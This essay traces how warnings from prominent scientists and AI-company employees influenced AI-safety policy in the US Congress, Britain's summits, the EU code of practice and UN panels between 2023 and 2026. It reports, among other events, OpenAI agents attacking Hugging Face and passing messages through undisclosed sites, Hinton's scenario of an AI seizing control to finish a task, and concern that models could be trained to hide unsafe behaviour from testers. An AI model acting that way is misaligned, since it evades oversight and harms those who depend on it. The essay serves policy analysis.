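In 2023 senators treated Bengio with respect but adopted few ideas that were his alone. Prominence may matter less to lawmakers than inside knowledge, personal sacrifice or good timing. Employees of AI companies provide a rough test of this, because some who were almost unknown outside the industry gave warnings much like Hinton's and Bengio's in 2024 and again in 2026.

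### The OpenAI warnings of 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the two Hinton students who won ImageNet in 2012, left the company in May 2024. His farewell message was friendly, and he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. The public warning came from Jan Leike, a less famous researcher who had led a team with Sutskever on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike resigned the same week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

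On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, but their requests were about secrecy. They wrote that companies knew far more about the risks than governments did, and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from talking. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

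When he left OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused to promise not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later backed down. He arguably risked more to speak freely than Hinton did, since Hinton had given his age as one reason for leaving Google.

Congress responded on a small scale. Five senators wrote to Altman in July with questions about safety and the agreements. In September Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from several former insiders, including William Saunders, who had signed the letter, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but it did not become law that year. California passed protections for them in SB 53.

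That is a closer match between a request and a law than anything in Hinton's record. The staff had asked for something narrow, and legislators already knew how to write whistleblower laws. Grassley had championed such laws for decades, so he may have needed little persuading. The letter is an imperfect test of what little-known people can achieve on their own, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The whistleblower measures also dealt with how companies treat their staff rather than the risk of extinction.

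### Coxon's resignation, 8 to 13 September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity.

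Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that extinction could come "in the next few years". Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days.

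Coxon was a good witness for this particular claim despite his lack of scientific fame. Reporting what AI researchers believe only requires having worked among them, whereas judging how dangerous AI is requires scientific expertise, which a Nobel laureate may well have more of. Named colleagues who still worked at Anthropic could also confirm his claim. Under Bayes' rule, each independent confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true. If a listener started at even odds and three such confirmations each tripled them, the odds would reach 27 to 1 (again with invented numbers). The real gain was smaller, because colleagues hear the same conversations and those who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post.

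Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. The same day, OpenAI emailed congressional offices and urged them to pass safety legislation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

By Thursday the reaction was broader than after earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), and included lawmakers who seldom play a large part in debates about AI. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on the talk show *The View* that he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks". His partners were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce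 it as early as the following week.

Reuters did not say how many lawmakers had spoken, but by Friday Solender put the number at dozens, mostly Democrats, out of 535 members of Congress. Their ideas ranged from a mandatory "kill switch" to a complete ban on superintelligence. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned to use them for a narrow bill about data centres. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators were also arguing again about how far their own bill should go.

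On Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies to slow down. Coxon called it "a substantial step" in a television interview the next day. He also said he had not been hoping for a big response and that its size showed the moment was "ripe", according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

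### The Cruz-Thune-Klobuchar bill

By Monday 14 September, a Senate aide and a lobbyist had described much of the draft bill to Rozen (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care) and could send government auditors to test their products. If the government thought a model unsafe, it could try to block the release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The same part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

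The draft went further than California's SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. But it would probably have overridden parts of that law, so its value depended on how firmly a commerce secretary would use the new powers. Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The negotiators also seem to have left out the licences that Bengio and Altman had both recommended in 2023. Under a licence requirement, a developer has to satisfy the government before proceeding, whereas under this draft the government would have had to act to stop the developer.

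Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, sources told Punchbowl News that the three had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to obtain injunctions (court orders to stop an activity). As with SB 1047, a company with precise objections affected the negotiations more visibly than the people who had warned of the risks.

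Other bills did no better. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence and Hawley had a safety bill, but senators expected none of them to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner of Virginia. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had taken part in the talks on the three senators' bill. She later published her own framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Her doing so suggests that she did not expect the three senators' bill to succeed soon. They appear not to have introduced it by early December.

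### Hinton's briefing on 16 September

Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private, hour-long briefing at the Capitol with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Cotra was an independent researcher who had investigated that summer's attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no company representative was due to speak. The Senate had begun in May 2023 by hearing from Altman and IBM.

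Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had maybe a year left to impose safety measures. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises his interview with *The Atlantic* the following week, in which he described an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. He said a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would realise that people wanted a better world to live in, but might still take control from them because that was the easiest way to get the work done.

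In 2023 he had said he had no simple solution to push, but now he wanted the government to have independent evaluators who test models. He thought a slowdown by the companies was better than nothing but not enough. He said the argument that resonated with the senators was a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe. He also compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

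The briefing had no clear effect on the bill. Rozen had described the government auditors two days before Hinton spoke, and Governor Newsom had recently signed a California law under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models. On the morning of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut", and the talks stalled within two weeks.

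The senators may still have learned a good deal from Hinton. Since the meeting was private, the public record of their reaction comes largely from Hinton, who is not a neutral judge of his own performance. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that Schumer made a consequential mistake in 2023 by holding much of the Senate's work on AI in private. Closed meetings may let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but they also prevent anyone else from checking whom the senators believed.

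### Which explanation fits the dates

Coxon may have hurried the three senators who wrote the bill, but he can't have started their work. Thune told Reuters in late July, six weeks before Coxon's post, that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while". His account contradicts Semafor's sources, who said, as LaCasse recounts, that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, and The News International, which credited Coxon with bringing the three together.

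The table compares the main possible causes with the two things they might explain.

| Possible cause | Date | Could it explain the start of work on the bill? | Could it explain the reaction of 8 to 11 September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's and Bengio's warnings | From 2023 | Yes | As background |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | Probably too late | Yes |
| Letter from AI company employees | 28 July | No | As background |
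| Coxon's resignation | 8 September | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's emails to Congress | 9 September | No | In part |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown | 12 September | No | No |
| Hinton's briefing | 16 September | No | No |

The runaway agents are the strongest alternative to Coxon as an explanation for lawmakers' response. In the same week as his post, six research groups said the OpenAI agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages, according to Stan. Sanders gave the agents' conduct as a reason for his briefing. Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and planned an investigation. A lawmaker who had read about the agents in August had a concrete reason to believe Coxon in September, which Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories could not offer in 2024.

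In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. If Reuters was right about earlier staff warnings, Coxon's resignation drew a broader response in Congress than the letter did. The signatories gave up little and made a technical request, while Coxon gave up his job and said that everyone might die. The letter may still have helped him by showing his colleagues that they could speak publicly and keep their jobs.

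Amodei's essay came too late to explain the first few days, but it probably kept attention on the subject. Leaders of other large AI companies also called for a slowdown, and AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday. Thune told reporters that day that Congress could put up "guardrails" without losing the AI race. Lawmakers who might have ignored a junior researcher now saw industry leaders partly agree with him.

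Hinton's and Bengio's contribution is the hardest to judge. By 2026 they had spent three years telling politicians that AI might kill everyone, so a member of Congress who read Coxon's post had probably heard the idea before. Several members also had bills ready. But the response was unusually broad because it included lawmakers who had seldom spoken forcefully on the subject, and three years of warnings from eminent scientists had not been enough to get them to do so. On this evidence, eminence helps scientists get access to politicians and may make later warnings easier to believe, but the size of the reaction seems to depend more on recent events.

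The comparison between 2024 and 2026 supports this. In both years little-known employees risked money to warn about their companies, so differences in standing or sacrifice can't easily explain why the second response was so much larger. By 2026 AI systems were more capable and agents had attacked real targets. Named employees also backed Coxon, and an election was two months away. With only two cases, nobody can say how much each of these differences mattered.

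### The sceptics' objections

According to Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, President Trump at first largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. On 14 September he said the government already had adequate powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which made the senators' bill less likely to become law even if both chambers passed it. Some Democrats had doubts too. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said extreme predictions usually undermined the credibility of those who made them. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save staff from having to study the subject.

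In November, Amodei proposed legislation for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, responded with a different charge, calling the plan "regulatory capture", *Axios* reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance with rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

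Anthropic's objection to the injunction power gives the charge some support, because the company was bargaining over how far the government could restrain it. But Anthropic had asked for disclosure requirements that would also apply to itself, and Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The charge fits Coxon much less well, because he had given up his shares and left the industry.

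Critics also raised questions about Coxon. Two days after his post, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become a lot more complicated. It is reasonable to doubt how much anyone could learn about Anthropic in four months. Coxon's earlier work at OpenAI partly reduces that doubt, as does the fact that Hubinger and Marks agreed with him about what Anthropic's researchers feared. He told ABC News that colleagues talked about the big risks around twice a week, but they could do that without expecting AI to kill everyone by 2030. The few employees who posted in agreement may not represent the people who build AI.

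### The White House Accord and the next Congress

On 29 September, fifteen days after calling existing powers adequate, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord was less of a reversal than it looks because its commitments are voluntary, which let him respond to the alarm and still refuse to sign a new law.

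The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The senators' draft would have had the government send its own auditors. Because the companies hire the auditors under the accord, an auditor who wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

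Coxon and the runaway agents may both have pushed Trump towards the accord, but he had begun something similar before Coxon resigned. LaCasse reports that the White House gave several technology companies an outline of a voluntary framework for AI security in August. More than two dozen campaigners from the left and right then asked the administration to publish the details. The events of September may have led it to make the arrangement public and set dates for it.

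The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. Some of those voters were probably thinking of electricity bills. Senate Democrats then began to debate how to regulate AI quickly, as the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, promised compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the harm they cause. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) reports that he cited recent cyber disruptions as the reason for urgency.

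Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado had asked both candidates for a plan they could begin on their first day. In his letter, published by his office (2026), he wrote that "AI experts" were warning of a growing short-term risk of catastrophe, without naming any. He wanted outside evaluation of AI systems, much as Hinton did. He also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people in control. Coxon's main fear was similar, but OpenAI had also told Congress in September that it worried about AI accelerating its own development.

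Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will have to start again. Thune will no longer be majority leader then, and supporters of a new bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

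## International summits and scientific advisory posts

The British government moved faster than Congress, announcing the first international summit on AI safety in June 2023, five weeks after the Times reported that Hinton had left Google. This decision is easier to trace than most because ministers published accounts of their meetings at the time, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, repeatedly named the people whose warnings had concerned him. Governments and international bodies later gave Bengio several advisory posts, which could keep officials aware of his concerns long after the news coverage of 2023.

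### How Britain decided to hold a safety summit

| Date, 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Ministers publish a white paper (a statement of planned policy) on AI regulation |
| April | Ministers create a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks |
| 19 to 21 May | G7 leaders discuss AI in Hiroshima |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the chiefs of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
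| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 18 June | Ministers appoint Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce |

In the white paper, the UK government proposed light regulation, mostly by existing regulators. But officials also planned a central team to monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, and one of their examples was existential risk from artificial general intelligence. The paper came out a week after the pause letter and a month before Hinton's resignation, so officials had presumably written most of it before the letter.

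A former Downing Street adviser recalled in The Spectator that his team had grown "increasingly concerned" after talking to researchers at technology companies, some of whom were frightened by what they were building. If he remembers correctly, these private conversations had alarmed some British officials before famous scientists raised AI risk in public, so Hinton and Bengio didn't introduce the government to the subject.

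After the meeting on 24 May, Sunak and the three company chiefs said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats" (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak had surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war (*Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, 2025).

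The dates don't quite fit, because the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen an early copy, since campaigners collect signatures before they publish, or the sources may have confused two conversations. The timing matters because TIME also reports that he invited the three chief executives to the summit on the day of the meeting. If he did, he had decided to hold the summit before the statement was published, so its publication could have affected how he presented the summit but not his decision to hold it.

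### Whose warnings Sunak cited

Sunak shared the extinction statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. A week later, officials mentioned the warning from "dozens of leading experts" near the top of the UK government's press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. They then listed Sunak's talks with G7 leaders and company chiefs, and quoted five executives but no academics. They mentioned no meeting with Hinton or Bengio. Hinton did tell the BBC in 2024 that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income.

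On the day of the announcement, Sunak told Sky News that "the creators themselves" had compared the risks to nuclear war and pandemics (McGrath, 2023, *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*). Five days later he told a London technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about it. In October he read out the extinction statement in full in a speech on AI (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said some experts thought such a disaster would never happen, but leaders had to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of it.

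Sunak was making a version of the costly-signal argument, but his words "creators" and "pioneers" covered both the scientists and the company chiefs. The first signatories were two scientists, Hinton and Bengio, followed by three company chiefs, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Without the scientists' signatures, the statement might have looked like an advertisement for the power of the companies' products. Sunak could still have cited Hinton if the chiefs had not signed, but he could not have said that the companies agreed.

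Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave MPs a different explanation for holding it a week after it ended, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected models with 10 to 100 times that investment in 2024. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do, he said, so Sunak had wanted governments to meet during "the calm before the storm". This argument doesn't depend on any scientist's reputation, though Clifford had reason to make the decision sound carefully planned.

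Clifford had also added to the alarm. Two days before the announcement, The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported his remarks alongside the extinction statement and Hinton's resignation. Other newspapers wrote that he expected AI to be capable of killing many people within two years, but the engineering institution IET reported that he said this did not reflect his views. The astronomer Martin Rees, who had warned about existential risks for two decades, was calmer that week. Nerlich quotes his view in The Independent that AI posed a pandemic-scale threat but would not mean the death of humanity.

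National ambition was another motive. Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. His officials announced in the press release that the data company Palantir would put its European AI headquarters in Britain, and argued that leaving the EU let the country act more quickly. The United States and the EU were already discussing rules, and Britain risked having little say unless it found a role of its own.

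*Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023) reported that ministers began briefing journalists about a tougher approach after scientists issued "apocalyptic warnings" and people panicked about ChatGPT. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as in "a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit. The scientists probably gave him a justification that voters would accept, and may have made him act sooner. In the published record, the company chiefs had more direct access to him than the scientists did. They also controlled the models his taskforce wanted to test.

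Some people with other concerns lost influence. Ministers dismissed a board of eight independent advisers who had been preparing to scrutinise how public bodies use algorithms, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. After the summit, four national academies, including the Royal Society, asked governments to deal with AI's immediate effects as well as existential risk (Academy of Medical Sciences, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*). Clifford told MPs that bias counted as a safety risk and that one session had covered it. His testimony is some evidence against distortion, but the advisers' dismissal suggests that ministers cared less about oversight of systems already in use.

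### Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. She then proposed a global body on AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Six weeks later, Sunak quoted the same statement and proposed an expert panel inspired by the IPCC.

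The quotation proves that the statement reached the Commission, but not that it changed the Commission's plans. In 2018, Canada and France had already announced an AI panel modelled on the IPCC. The panel became the Global Partnership on AI, and Bengio co-chaired one of its working groups while he still thought runaway AI was a remote prospect.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) treats the speech as a victory for the companies. Kayser-Bril notes that the Commission's 2021 documents never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, and that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds after repeating the extinction statement. He suggests that company chiefs were using future dangers to make present harms look small.

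His comparison with 2021 is useful evidence that the framing changed. But he attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and leaves out Hinton and Bengio, who had no AI company to protect. He also writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act "a few months later", but in December 2023, three months after the speech, negotiators agreed on duties for the most powerful general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's original proposal. The Commission did not propose delaying other parts of the Act until November 2025.

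### How Bengio came to chair the international report

Bengio joined the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, alongside national security officials, according to the taskforce's first progress report. At the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November, countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, according to the UK government's summary. Clifford told MPs that persuading him to lead it had been "an achievement for the UK" and mentioned Bengio's Turing Award.

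The Turing Award cannot have been the only reason Bengio was chosen as chair, because Hinton and LeCun had shared it. LeCun dismissed existential risk, and Hinton disliked proposing policies. Bengio was a university professor who had chaired international work before, and he now took the danger seriously. His change of position probably helped, since a government planning a summit on extreme risks was unlikely to choose a chair who dismissed them. But his earlier experience would have made him a strong candidate for almost any international report on AI.

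The team publishes a review of the evidence, with no policy recommendations, and has timed each main edition for a summit.

| Edition | Date | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris |
| Two shorter updates | October and November 2025 | None |
| Second full report | February 2026 | New Delhi |

The team added the updates because AI was changing too quickly for a single annual report, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). In January 2025, Bengio had already had to add a note about an OpenAI model announced after his colleagues finished the text.

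### How the report deals with disagreement

More than 100 experts contributed to the second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Specialists commented on early drafts. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a combined draft, as did senior advisers and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's writers are freer to publish something that a government dislikes, but governments that take part have also committed themselves to less.

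Hinton, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were senior advisers to the report. So was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies. His frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor.

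The International AI Safety Report mostly handles disagreement among experts by describing it. The 2024 edition marked areas of consensus and dissent, according to the UK government. The January 2025 edition said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It did not say how many experts were in each group, so a minister could not tell whether a view was held by one expert or by half the field. The 2026 edition used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, and concluded that progress before 2030 might slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

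In their report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer harm that earlier action would have prevented. Hinton and Bengio had argued in 2023 that governments should prepare before anyone could prove the danger. The report describes the same problem but leaves the choice to governments.

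Bengio's team narrowed the scope of its report in 2026. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the new one covers only "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, including fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control. Bengio's stated reasons are that evidence about these risks is especially uncertain and that a new UN panel has a broader scope. This division of labour is sensible if officials read both reports, but those who read only Bengio's will learn little about discrimination, which was one of his concerns in 2018.

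### Whether governments have used it

Some of the evidence shows that governments value the report, but not that any official changed a decision after reading it. A British and an Indian minister each wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, and the British minister called it "an essential tool" for policymakers. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the findings and names Liming Zhu, of the national research agency, as Australia's member of the panel.

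California provides better evidence that Bengio's report influenced policy. The expert group that Fei-Fei Li helped lead drew on the 2025 edition in its advice to Governor Newsom, and sorted AI's dangers into the same three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. SB 53 followed the group's recommendations, but those on disclosure and whistleblowers came from other sources. Bengio's report therefore contributed more to the group's evidence and categories than to the law's provisions.

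Evidence can also be hard to separate from advice. IISD, a think tank that follows UN policy, wrote that the 2026 report "recommends" layering several methods of managing risk, although the report's writers say they make no policy recommendations.

The report still depends heavily on Britain. The British government commissioned it, the British institute for testing AI provides the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. The United States nominated a panel member for the earlier editions but is not among the countries listed in 2026, while China is. Its absence is a serious loss because most of the companies whose models the report assesses are American.

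### The EU code of practice

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a model developer's worldwide turnover. Bengio moved from reviewing evidence to helping write rules when he became chair of the group on technical measures against "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models.

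The Commission published the code in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models must assess four dangers before release: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also write a safety framework, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. Most leading developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

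Of the rules backed by law, the EU code of practice most closely matches Bengio's fears, but he was one of many authors. About 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, and a different group, led by the Austrian researcher Matthias Samwald, worked on which risks to include. EU legislators had also mentioned problems of human control in the preamble to the Act. Comparing the successive drafts could show which safety measures came from Bengio's group, which would be a fairer test of his influence than the final list of dangers.

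### Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Yao won the Turing Award in 2000 and teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, he met with Bengio, Russell and other scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park in England. They called their meetings the International Dialogues on AI Safety and held later ones in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Diplomats call such talks "track 2" because the participants don't represent their governments and can discuss ideas that officials are not ready to endorse.

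In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, seeking power, helping design weapons of mass destruction, launching cyberattacks by itself, or deceiving its makers. Hinton signed the statement, and in July 2025 he attended the Shanghai meeting.

Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement in Seoul that mentioned deception and autonomous replication among AI's severe risks. The Beijing meeting may have influenced this wording, but companies were already testing their models for these abilities. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement, even though Chinese scientists had agreed with Western ones on the danger.

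Clifford's evidence shows why agreement between governments was harder. He told MPs he had done some track 2 work with China while preparing for Bletchley. China signed the summit declaration and backed Bengio's report, but the organisers held the talks on testing models only with "like-minded" countries. Clifford said Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets, and that such intrusive tests required governments that already cooperated on security. Scientists from both sides can compare arguments without revealing how a new model might help someone build a weapon, but government testers need to find that out.

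### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, are the co-chairs. According to Mila, the institute Bengio founded, the panel has 40 experts from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity.

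The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN conference on AI in Geneva. Its members found that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing abilities. Like Bengio's other report, this one makes no policy recommendations. It also leaves out military uses and autonomous weapons. The members judged the evidence on AI's economic and environmental effects too uneven for firm conclusions.

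The panel is a stronger sign of durability than the British report because it has a permanent mandate from the General Assembly and doesn't depend on one government's interest. But its members have less direct access to the companies. Since Bengio helps lead both, governments should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation of his views.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Main declaration | Who signed |
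|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain |
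| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI impact | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |

The organisers dropped "safety" from the title after the first summit, at Bletchley, while the number of signatories grew to about 90. More countries could sign because the later texts were about access, growth and inclusion, and committed them to little on dangerous models. The Bletchley signatories had acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though they did not use the word "extinction".

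Clifford told MPs that in the summer of 2023 the organisers would have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda. By that standard they succeeded for a while. In Paris, though, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain declined to sign the summit statement for a different reason, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

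The Seoul summit's more lasting result was a separate set of commitments. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, so the count is better evidence that the practice has survived than that it is strict.

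The British government also dropped "safety" from the name of its testing institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fortune described this as dropping its safety focus (Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). The institute's American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation four months later. The British institute has nevertheless kept much of the role Sunak gave it. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release in 2026, the institute was the only non-American body with access to assess it, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank. Within a week, the institute warned that the model could break into previously secure infrastructure.

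But the institute's power is limited. In 2023, officials asked the companies for full copies of their models but withdrew the request after the companies firmly resisted, TIME reports. Officials did get the companies to agree not to log the government's tests, since a company that watched them could train its model to hide unsafe behaviour. By January 2025, testers had examined 16 models but often kept their results secret, so outsiders could not tell whether companies had fixed the problems testers found.

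Sunak was already cautious about regulating AI in October 2023, when he said in a speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The scientists' warnings had persuaded him to pay for testing and hold a summit, but he never supported the licences that Bengio wanted. By November 2025, when he was a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, he appears to have become more opposed to regulation. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) reports that he told a conference that month, "The right thing to do here is not to regulate."

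### The Paris Call and the UN appeal of November 2026

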